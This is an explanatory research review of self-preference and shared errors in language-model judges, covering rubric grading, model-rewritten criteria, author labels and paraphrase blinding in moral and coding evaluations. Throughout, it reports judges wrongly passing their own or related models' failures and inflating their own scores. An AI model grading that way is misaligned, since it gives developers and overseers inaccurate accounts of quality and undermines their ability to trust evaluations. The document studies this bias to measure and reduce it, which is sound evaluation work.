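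On MMLU, Qwen2.5 3B voted for its own wrong answers 53.9% of the time and for the substitutes 51.1% of the time. The rates differ by only 2.8 percentage points, so hardly any of this voting is self-preference, but the judge would rank Student A above Student B at either rate.

Mahbub and Feng argue that eliminating self-preference completely would require a judge's decisions to be independent of its beliefs about what is correct. They suggest the more modest aim of keeping a judge from relying too heavily on its prior belief. Full independence would defeat the purpose of moral grading, since the developer is using the judge for its moral beliefs.

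### Shared errors between unrelated models

Using an unrelated model as the judge removes the circularity to the extent that the new judge makes different mistakes from the generator. It will still reward the student for any mistakes it shares with the generator.

Chance alone makes two accurate models agree on most questions, so a measure of similarity has to subtract that agreement. Goel and colleagues build theirs on a measure called error consistency. For yes-or-no questions it is

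$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the example, the base model and the generator have $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.80$ and $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, which gives $k = 0.47$. Student B scores 0.62 and Student A scores 1. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to questions with more than two options, counting different wrong answers as disagreement and taking account of how confident each model is.

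Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, they still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, which were significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, with 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5 7B. They acknowledge that they haven't shown similarity to be the cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if judges accept the mistakes they would have made themselves.

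Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models with no obvious connection. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. The developer could therefore pick a judge that looks unrelated to her generator but makes nearly all the same mistakes.

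Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same with recent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose between answers that already had reference labels. On RewardBench, a general test, the three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors correlated at 0.56, where 0 means independence and 1 means identical errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns the safety of answers and is closer to moral judgment, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels, since good judges will all seem to make the same error on a mislabeled answer.

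A correlation of that size could change the ranking in the 100-dilemma example. Suppose an unrelated judge is also wrong on 20 dilemmas and grades by its own verdicts, and Student B corrects the same proportion of the generator's errors whether or not the judge shares them. The judge then ranks B above A only if it shares fewer than 10 of the generator's 20 errors. If the two models' errors were independent, they would share 4, and the judge would put B ahead by 6 points. With a correlation of 0.56, they would share about 13, and the judge would put B behind by 3. This is only an illustration, because Hossain and colleagues measured errors in judging, not in answering dilemmas, and at different levels of accuracy.

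Weaker judges make mistakes that are more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between their frontier judges and small open models. But the small models averaged only 66% accuracy on RewardBench, so the developer would replace shared errors with a larger number of new ones.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the gold label. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of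 automated grader, and the language models repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident errors. The paper's data are not enough to tell whether the cause is shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

The main reply to the circularity argument is that a model may be better at judging answers than at writing them. Many people who couldn't write a good proof can follow one, and a generator might similarly recognize a point in a student's answer that it missed when writing its own.

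*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that judging an answer is generally easier than writing one, because writing requires searching a vast space of possible answers while judging requires assessing only one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this to chains of deduction, where an author has to find a path from the premises to the conclusion and a checker only has to confirm that each step is valid.

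The evidence on language models is more mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the advantage of checking over writing is fragile when the checker is imperfect. One study it cites found no such advantage on factual questions, although *The Future of Facts* explains that result differently. Another found cases in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that better problem-solvers are also better judges. This means a strong generator will usually judge well, but the circularity argument concerns the questions that the generator gets wrong.

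In moral advice, the reply works for some mistakes and not others. Judging a yes-or-no verdict is no easier than giving one, because the generator chooses between the same two options both times. But noticing a good consideration is easier than thinking of it, so if the generator simply forgot that the patient might still be in danger, it may well see the importance of this when it reads Student B's answer. If it had already considered the danger and given it too little weight, reading about it again will probably change nothing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* similarly concedes that where no exact check exists, the judge gives only an approximate opinion about quality, so choosing answers by it improves them on average without guaranteeing that they are right.

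### Reflection and consistency

Reflection might also expose an error. In tests by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably reduce self-preference in the strict sense. But judges did side with their own mistakes less often, with the largest drop when they reasoned at length, and the circularity argument depends on how often this happens, whatever the reason.

The reduction was proportionally larger on mathematics and code than on MMLU, which makes sense if reflection works by exposing contradictions. A judge can put a wrong solution back into an equation and find that it fails. But a generator that overvalues loyalty to a friend will overvalue it again each time it reconsiders the nurse's dilemma. Reflection can still help if the mistake conflicts with the generator's other judgments, for example if it judges in other dilemmas that patients have a right to know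 what happened to them.

A better reply is that the student may improve on the generator by being more consistent. Suppose 10 of the generator's 20 errors are slips, where it gave the wrong verdict once but would give the right one four times out of five. If Student B corrects exactly those 10, the generator will probably agree with B on about 8 of them when grading, because B's verdict is the one it usually gives. Fine-tuning could produce such a student. If the generator recommends disclosure in 80% of similar cases, a student that has learned this proportion and always gives its most probable verdict will recommend disclosure every time. The circularity argument therefore applies mainly to settled errors, which the generator repeats whenever it considers the question.

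There are two reasons to expect $s$ to be low: judging is easier than writing, and reflection exposes errors. But the developer can measure $s$ only on dilemmas where someone knows that the generator is wrong. Without an answer key, she can only count how often her judge prefers an answer that contradicts its own verdict, and a high count could mean either that the judge is correcting its errors or that it is abandoning right answers. In the comparison between the base model and Student A, the judge that sides with its own view 90% of the time when right and 35% when wrong would prefer the base model's answer on about 5 of the 20 disputed dilemmas, and it would be right to do so in about two thirds of those cases. An otherwise identical judge that defends its right answers only 60% of the time would prefer the base model's answer on about 9, and it would be right in only a third of them.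 The second judge looks more open-minded, and without a key the developer can't tell that it is worse.

She can test consistency without an answer key. If she asks the generator and the student each dilemma several times, in different words, she can see which changes its verdict more often. She can also check whether the student, when it departs from one of the generator's answers, gives the verdict the generator usually gives. If it does, the generator's approval reflects more than agreement with a single answer. But these tests can show only that the student is more consistent. The small Gemma model that learned from its own preferences became more consistent on ambiguous dilemmas, while its accuracy on the fables fell.

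## Whether written rubrics keep the bias out of moral grading

So far the developer's judge has had only its own moral views as a standard. With a rubric, people could write the criteria in advance. For the nurse's dilemma, these might include "points out that the patient may still be in danger" or "weighs loyalty to the friend against the patient's interests". The judge would only have to mark whether each answer meets them.

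A written rubric that doesn't mention phrasing would give a judge less opportunity to reward its own prose style. A judge that would have told the nurse to stay silent could still detect that an answer mentions the danger to the patient, so the grade would depend less on whether judge and student agree. But this works only if the judge marks every model's answers equally strictly and someone other than the generator writes the criteria.

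### How judges mark their own failures

To test the marking, Pombal and colleagues had twelve judges from five families mark answers by all twelve models. A ratio of 1 again means that a judge wrongly passes its own failures as often as those of unrelated models.

The IFEval test has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but it had failed only 32 criteria and, as judge, wrongly passed 7 of them, so the confidence interval is wide, from 0.48 to 2.53. On LiveCodeBench, the programming test, most models failed far more criteria, and eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1.

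GPT-5's ratio of 20 on that test looks less extraordinary next to the error rates behind it.

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
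| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku wrongly passed the same share of their own failures, but GPT-5's ratio is twelve times as high because it almost never made that mistake with other models' programs. The gap in percentage points is a useful second measure because a small denominator doesn't inflate it. GPT-5 still has the largest gap, at 36 points compared with 20 for Llama 4 Maverick.

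A model can also have a high ratio without inflating its score much. GPT-5's programs passed 94.2% of the tests, so wrongly passing 128 failures could add only about 2 points to its total. Llama 4 Scout's programs failed about half of the tests, and wrongly passing 2,300 of those failures could add about 40 points to its total. Its ratio is only 1.2 because it graded other models' programs nearly as leniently.

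The developer's judge didn't write her student's answers, so evidence on how judges treat related models is also relevant. On code, GPT-5's ratio was 11.9 for programs by GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same company, and GPT-oss-120B's ratio for GPT-5's programs was 9.0. Evidently, a judge can grade a related model's failures leniently even when the criterion is completely objective. However, the developer's student isn't in the judge's model family, so these figures may not apply to it.

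### Other forms of grading, more reasoning and more judges

Pombal and colleagues gave nine open judges the same IFEval criteria in different formats. Self-preference was much more severe in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading. They suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it sees another answer beside it. Asking the judge for the fraction of criteria met worked about as well as having it mark each criterion separately. Marking one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than marking the whole list at once.

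The comparison gives the developer a good reason to replace "which answer reasons better?" with a list of criteria, but it covers only checkable instructions and leaves out GPT-5 and Claude because of the cost.

Letting the judge reason for longer didn't help. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval stayed between 1.47 and 1.71 at every setting. Claude Sonnet's rose from 0.98 at the default setting to about 1.6 when Pombal and colleagues set a reasoning effort explicitly, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. As on code, part of the ratio's rise may be arithmetic, since a more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes about other models, which shrinks the ratio's denominator.

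A majority vote of five judges, one from each family, reduced the bias on code considerably. For GPT-5's programs, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two other judges passed each failure that still got through. Errors that several judges miss therefore explain the remaining 4.2 better than GPT-5's favoritism does. On criteria that every model had failed, the five judges agreed more than chance would predict, so they were wrongly passing some of the same answers. Pombal and colleagues found that the accuracy of the judges on a panel mattered more than the number of families.

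### Medical advice

HealthBench is closer to moral advice because many of its criteria call for judgment. It has no answer key, so the gold label was again a majority vote of five models. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, the highest of the twelve. Six judges had ratios clearly above 1, and four had ratios clearly below 1, including both Llama models (0.71 and 0.80). But both Llama models showed the bias on code, where they favored their own programs.

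Pombal and colleagues expressed the bias in points by subtracting each model's reference score from the judge's score. They then subtracted the judge's average difference across all twelve models to remove general leniency or strictness. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many on a 100-point scale. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many, and the two larger models in its family gave themselves 8.5 and 5.8 too many.

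Other judges' scores help separate self-preference from ordinary error. Six of them also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so perhaps half of the 10.9 points by which it overrated itself has nothing to do with self-preference. No other judge overrated GPT-5 by more than 1.9 points, so most of the 4.6 points by which it overrated itself is probably self-preference. Five of the twelve judges scored themselves slightly below their baseline, so self-preference was common in this test but not universal.

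The ratio explains little of GPT-5's 4.6-point advantage. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of unrelated models' failures. The extra passes amount to less than 1% of all criteria for its answers. Unless those criteria carry unusually large weights, most of the advantage must come from GPT-5 denying earned credit to other models more often than to itself. A developer who checks only for undeserved passes would miss that part of the bias.

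The reference has a weakness, because each of the five voting models helps decide what counts as its own error. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 1.00, but this rose to 1.26 when Pombal and colleagues rebuilt the reference without that model's vote. This matters for moral grading because the two moral studies below use GPT-oss-120B as their grader.

Judges over-marked their own answers more on some kinds of criteria than on others. A regression on about 212,000 marks estimated how much each property of a criterion added to this tendency. Negative criteria raised the odds of over-marking by a further 8%. Criteria about emergency referrals and global health each roughly doubled the odds, and criteria under the communication theme multiplied them by 6.5. The interval for communication runs from 1.1 to about 38, so the direction is fairly clear but the size isn't. A separate category for communication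 quality showed no effect, so the result doesn't mean that judges are especially biased about good prose.

### A moral test with criteria written by philosophers

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied rubric grading to moral reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, an AI system has to decide by itself what to do, for instance whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

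Fifty-three people with a doctorate or other experience in moral philosophy wrote the 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. A second expert reviewed every list. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, explains how the considerations bear on one another, gives useful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An answer earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and of every negative criterion it avoids. Its score is the share of the total weight that it earns.

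For the nurse's dilemma, suppose the criteria are mentioning the danger to the patient (+3), weighing loyalty to the friend (+2), suggesting how to report the error (+1) and advising her to falsify the record (−3). An answer that mentions the danger, suggests how to report the error and doesn't advise falsification, but ignores loyalty, earns 3 + 1 + 3 of 9 points, or 78%.

The score is designed not to depend on the verdict. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for both possible conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A student that corrects one of the generator's verdicts can therefore earn full marks even if the generator disagrees, but a high score doesn't mean the verdict is right.

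Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so Chiu and colleagues also report the score per 1,000 characters, based on the average length of the model's answers. The developer would need a similar adjustment if fine-tuning made her student wordier.

### What the check on the marker can detect

Chiu and colleagues use a model to mark answers, and they checked candidate models for this job more carefully than most researchers do. Two experts independently marked answers by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 to 100 dilemmas, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.75). For each of 7,176 answer-criterion pairs, the team randomly chose one expert's mark as the gold label and compared the candidates' marks with it.

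They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which averages a marker's performance on met and unmet criteria and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. They calculated each candidate's score separately for the three models and the two kinds of dilemma, then kept the lowest of the five values to guard against a marker that does well on average but badly on one model. GPT-5 scored highest at 77.5, but its marking cost \$156. They chose GPT-oss-120B, which scored 76.3 and cost \$1.91.

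The check shows that the marker is reasonably accurate, but it couldn't show whether GPT-oss-120B favors itself, because the sample contained none of its own answers. The check also treats undeserved passes and undeserved failures alike. Suppose two models each meet 70 of 100 criteria, and the marker wrongly passes the first model on 10 criteria and wrongly fails the second on 10. The first model scores 80 and the second scores 60, but the marker's macro-F1 is similar for both, at about 87 and 89. To detect favoritism, a developer should count undeserved passes and undeserved failures separately for each model, and include the judge's own student in the sample.

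### Who judged whom in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*

Even when people write the criteria, later researchers may use models to revise them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underrates models, partly because many of the human criteria are too narrow. They had models write their own lists of criteria for the same dilemmas, compared these with the philosophers' lists and rewrote many of the philosophers' criteria. Models made most of the decisions along the way:

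| Decision | Who made it | Whose result depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model's list include the point of each human criterion? | GPT-oss-120B | Seven models |
| Which considerations appear only in the model's list or only in the human one? | GPT-5.4, together with a measure of textual similarity | Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 |
| Which human criteria are too narrow, and how should they read instead? | GPT-5.4, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer | Every scored model, including both of these |
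| Does an answer meet the criterion? | GPT-oss-120B | Thirteen models, and separately GPT-oss-120B |

In the first comparison, lists by three frontier models captured 84% to 89% of the content of the human lists. But lists by four small, older models captured 81% to 86%, and Mistral 7B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either nearly every model can list what a moral philosopher would look for, or the marker too readily finds matches in a long list. Scoring each human list against a model's list for a different dilemma would help distinguish these explanations.

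The second comparison used 100 dilemmas in which the human lists contained unusually many points of their own. A consideration counted as new only if the similarity measure and GPT-5.4 placed it on the same side. Across the eleven models, 5,748 considerations appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 only in the human ones, a ratio of 2.26. GPT-5.4 itself had the highest ratio, 4.44 (741 to 167), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.88.

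GPT-5.4's lead in new considerations could mean that it recognized the value of its own points more readily than that of others, that it wrote the best list, or that it wrote the longest one. On a different sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote 3,619 criteria, while the other ten models wrote between 2,288 and 2,983. Dividing the number of new considerations by the length of the list gives about 20% for GPT-5.4, 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 23% for Qwen 3.5 397B, which puts GPT-5.4 sixth of eleven. The samples differ, so this is only a rough correction, but it suggests that length accounts for much of GPT-5.4's lead. Repeating the step with a judge from another family would test whether GPT-5.4's preference for its own points explains the rest.

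The prompt also identified the lists to the judge, calling them "Rubric H" and "Rubric M" and asking for the results under the names "human_only" and "model_only". A general preference for model-written criteria could therefore have influenced both the total of 2.26 and GPT-5.4's own result. Nearly half of the models' new considerations fall under "practical wisdom or framing", such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting practical steps. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that one could dispute whether these are substantive moral considerations.

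### The rewritten criteria

The largest effect came from rewriting the criteria. MoReBench told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 human criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against this instruction and proposed a new version of each one that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced each proposal. Together they changed 44% of the criteria. In one dilemma, the original criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version requires it to address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options.

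With the new criteria, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, a gain of 18.4 points. The two models that rewrote the criteria didn't clearly benefit. GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points and rose from ninth to fifth, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 17.3 and fell from sixth to tenth.

GPT-oss-120B didn't seem to favor itself much either. It gave its own answers 70.2 before the rewrite and 84.5 afterward, which would have ranked it tenth and then thirteenth of fourteen. Its gain of 14.3 points was the smallest. It may still be biased, since without independent marks nobody knows whether its answers deserved an even lower score.

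Zhu and Lazar make a good case that some of the original criteria were too narrow. In 5,181 pairs where a human criterion and a model's criterion made the same or nearly the same point, answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%. The human version often included an extra requirement, such as assessing a dormitory room "honestly" as a home for a large dog. Three judges from different model families also agreed that the human criteria were the least general of those from fifteen sources.

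Those judges' marks show a slight self-preference. Each of the three judges had written one of the lists. For each of these lists, the table shows how far the pass rate was above or below the average for all the AI lists, first as graded by its author and then as graded by the other two judges.

| Author of the list | According to itself | According to the other two judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
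| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.8 | +3.6 | 2.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.1 | +6.3 | 3.8 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | +1.8 | −3.6 | 5.4 points |

All three judges were more generous to their own lists than the other two were. This comparison isn't in the paper and has no significance test, and three judges are too few to generalize from. The judges also placed the human criteria 17 to 26 points below the AI average. These differences are much smaller than that, so self-preference can't explain the gap, but a taste shared by all three models could.

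The rewrite also made the test somewhat less able to distinguish between models. On the rewritten criteria, three strong models averaged 96.3% and two small ones 94.4%. Gemma 3 4B scored within a point of GPT-5.4 overall. The developer can't tell whether her student improved from a criterion that nearly every model meets.

More importantly, GPT-5.4 now helps set the standard. Its judgment of what "most good responses" would include may well be based on the responses that models like itself usually give. A student trained on such responses will meet the revised criteria more easily, whether or not those criteria are better. The developer could use a model to flag narrow criteria, but people should decide which ones to change, preferably before they see any model's score.

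### Direct evidence on moral answers

There seems to be no published experiment in which a generator grades a student trained on the generator's own moral answers. The closest evidence is about how models respond to GPT-5's suggestions for resolving moral dilemmas.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 307 dilemmas with two options each and added two alternatives to each dilemma, one that was a compromise between the original options and one that changed the terms of the conflict. People wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people and fifteen models then chose the most appropriate of the four options for each dilemma. The table shows how often they chose an added alternative.

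| Who chose | When people wrote the alternatives | When GPT-5 wrote them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% | 1.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% | 45.1 points |
| Other closed models (average) | 45.4% | 86.1% | 40.8 points |
| Open models (average) | 34.5% | 75.1% | 40.6 points |

GPT-5 chose an alternative twice as often when it had written the alternatives itself. Most of the other models shifted almost as much, and five shifted more, including Qwen 3.5 122B (51.7 points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (49.2 points). Nearly all of the shift therefore appears to come from a taste that models share and people don't, rather than from self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, with a shift of only 14 points.

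The two sets contain different dilemmas, so Choi and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. The people's choices were nearly equal, which is some reassurance that the GPT-5 alternatives weren't simply attached to dilemmas that needed an alternative more.

The wording of the options may also help explain the shift. GPT-5 had written or reworded the original two options in both sets, so when people wrote the alternatives, the models chose between two options in GPT-5's wording and two in human wording. When GPT-5 wrote the alternatives, all four options were in its wording. The models may have avoided the human prose as much as they favored the new ideas. If so, a panel of unrelated judges could unfairly favor the developer's student over any answer in a more human style. The effect on a comparison with the base model would depend on how that model writes.

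The models' preference may also be partly justified. Philosophy specialists rated 80 of the alternatives on checklists for three ethical traditions. GPT-5's alternatives scored between 85 and 93 out of 100, and the human ones between 73 and 77. Alternatives by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B also scored higher than the human ones. The specialists found more of the qualities on their checklists in the models' text, but people who simply chose an option did not prefer it.

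Zhu and Lazar cite other studies in which people rated models' moral reasoning highly. In one by Dillion and colleagues, a language model rivaled an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise, and in one by Kilov and colleagues, people judged models' moral reasoning to be at least as good as humans' under favorable conditions. The developer therefore can't assume that human raters will correct her judge's preference for its own style, since they may share it. If she asks them only for an overall impression, their ratings could contain the same error as the judge's. It would be better to have them mark specific criteria, and to check separately whether the reasoning remains sound when the wording changes. Zhu and Lazar also cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which morally irrelevant emotional context shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in dilemmas with little ambiguity.

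## What blinding and paraphrasing remove

If a judge favors answers because of who wrote them or how they sound, the developer could try to hide the features that reveal the author. She can remove the author's name with no effort, and she can hide the style by having every answer rewritten. But she can't hide the opinion an answer expresses without deleting the verdict and the reasons, which are what she wants graded.

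### Author names

Most experiments that find self-preference or preference leakage never tell the judge who wrote an answer. Mahbub and Feng, for example, call the two candidates "Answer1" and "Answer2", and their stronger judges still favor their own mistakes. Leaving out names is therefore not enough to remove the bias, but it is still worth doing because names have a large effect of their own.

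In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of the same ten titles. All three models then chose the best post for each title, first without model names, then with the true names, then with the names swapped in two different ways. The table shows how often each judge chose its own post. An even split would be 33%.

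| Judge | No names | True names | Own post under a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% (as Gemini) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (as Claude) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% (as Gemini) |

The names seem to have influenced votes mainly through reputation. Posts gained votes when labeled Claude and lost them when labeled Gemini, even when Gemini was the judge. A name can also mask a bias. Without names, Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time, while the other two judges chose Gemini's posts 7% to 12% of the time. With the true names, this preference disappeared, probably because Gemini marked down anything labeled Gemini. The experiment has only 30 posts and no gold labels, so the exact percentages mean little, but the swings are large.

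*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the effect of reputation by never naming a model. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The prompt attributed each selection either to the judge ("your own selection") or to "another language model", and each label was false half the time.

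Judges gave their own selections an average score of 4.92 when the label was "your own selection" and 4.50 when it was "another language model". They gave other models' selections 4.91 and 4.48 under the same labels. Scores were therefore about 0.43 points higher with the "your own selection" label, whichever model had made the selection. The true author made almost no difference, partly because Chae and colleagues had paired selections that the judge scored about equally without labels.

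All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered their scores for the others. Claude and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others. Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, rated from 1 to 10, and found a smaller effect. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. They also cite a study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges ranked sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown.

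If the developer told her judge which answers it had written, the student would probably be at a disadvantage against the generator. The comparison between the student and the base model would be less biased, because both would count as "another language model". Neither experiment tested a label such as "a model trained on your answers", so its effect is unknown.

The answer itself can also contain a name. Some students trained on Claude's answers call themselves Claude, so the developer should search the answers for the names of models and companies before grading.

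### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng tested whether a judge that is less able to recognize its own answer also favors it less. They used the five judges and the reading questions from their recognition test, where each answer gave an option and an explanation. The strongest judge, DeepSeek-V3, gave itself a win rate of 73% against the other models when it deserved 66%.

Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. It could not choose very common words or words that appeared in the question. The rival's answer stayed the same. After this change, the judges, especially the stronger ones, recognized their own answers less often. They were also less likely to vote for their own answer when it was wrong.

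Mahbub and Feng then tested four more judges and got the same result. The table shows how often each judge recognized its own answer and how often it voted for that answer when the answer was wrong.

| Judge | Recognition, original | Recognition, two words replaced | Vote for own wrong answer, original | Vote for own wrong answer, two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 73.2% | 66.5% |
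| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 71.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.1% |

A drop of 3 to 7 percentage points is impressive for replacing just two words with synonyms, but three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Some of the drop may also be an artifact, because Mahbub and Feng discard verdicts that change with the order of the answers. A wrong verdict that becomes inconsistent is no longer counted, even though the judge hasn't started to choose the right answer.

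A synonym can also make an explanation slightly worse, which would give the judge a good reason to like it less. To check for this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same pairs to judges that had written neither answer, and these judges changed their preferences much less than the judge that had written one of them. They also hired 30 people to compare the original and altered versions of 500 answers. Five people rated each answer, and overall they showed no significant preference for either version.

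These checks make it unlikely that lower quality explains the drop, but they don't show that weaker recognition does. Mistral Small almost never identified its own answer even before the paraphrase, yet it voted for its own wrong answers more often than any other judge in the table and improved the most when two words changed. Mahbub and Feng found a similar pattern with code. They had another model rewrite Llama 3.3 70B's programs in a different style and confirmed that the new versions gave the same output. When Llama's program was wrong and GPT-3.5's was right, Llama chose the right one 23% of the time before the rewrite and 55% afterward. Its recognition score hardly changed, rising from 13.6% to 14.3%. The samples are small, but the familiarity hypothesis explains these results better than recognition does, since changing the style makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote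 it, whether or not the model can identify the text as its own.

Roytburg and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the synonyms helped every judge by reducing self-preference. They applied their substitution control to three of the five original judges on the same kind of questions. Only Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers more often than for another model's, by 6.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B voted for their own less often, by 6.5 and 7.6 points. By this measure, the two small judges had no self-preference for the synonyms to remove, so their improvement must have some other cause. The control didn't cover DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick, which had a stronger preference for their own wrong answers.

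The developer also needs her judge to keep choosing its own answers when they are better. Mahbub and Feng measured accuracy on all questions where exactly one answer was right, and six of their nine judges improved. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, 5.35%. DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, 2.8%, because it gave up more correct votes for itself than incorrect ones. A developer who chose the strongest judge she could afford might therefore reduce its bias but get less accurate grades.

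### When the rival sounds like the judge

Replacing two words leaves most of the style in place. To remove more of it, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer while keeping the meaning, so that both answers sounded like the judge. The judges then picked out their own answers more often than before, and were more likely to vote for them when those answers were wrong. If style were the only cause of the bias, the bias should have shrunk further.

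Mahbub and Feng explain this by shared belief. The two answers still differed in which option they gave, and the judge had chosen one of those options when it answered the question itself. Because the judge had reworded both answers, they no longer differed in style, so it preferred the answer it agreed with. Its better score on recognition fits this explanation, since it could distinguish the answers only by what they claimed.

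Another possible explanation is that the paraphrase damaged the rival's answer. A model whose own answer is B may write a weak version of the argument for C, even when told to preserve the meaning. The human ratings cover only the synonyms, not these paraphrases, so they can't rule this out. Either explanation is a problem for a developer who wants to use her judge as the paraphraser.

In another experiment, Mahbub and Feng tested style against belief by having the judge and its rival write new explanations for each other's options. The judge then chose between its own option in the rival's words and the rival's option in its own words. After this swap, the three stronger judges chose the rival's correct option more often, and the two weaker judges chose their own wrong option more often.

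Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong judges prefer their own writing even when it contradicts their original choice. But strong models probably write better explanations. If so, a strong judge gave the correct option a better argument than it had before, and a weak judge received a better argument for its mistake. Both results could then come from the quality of the arguments, without any preference for style.

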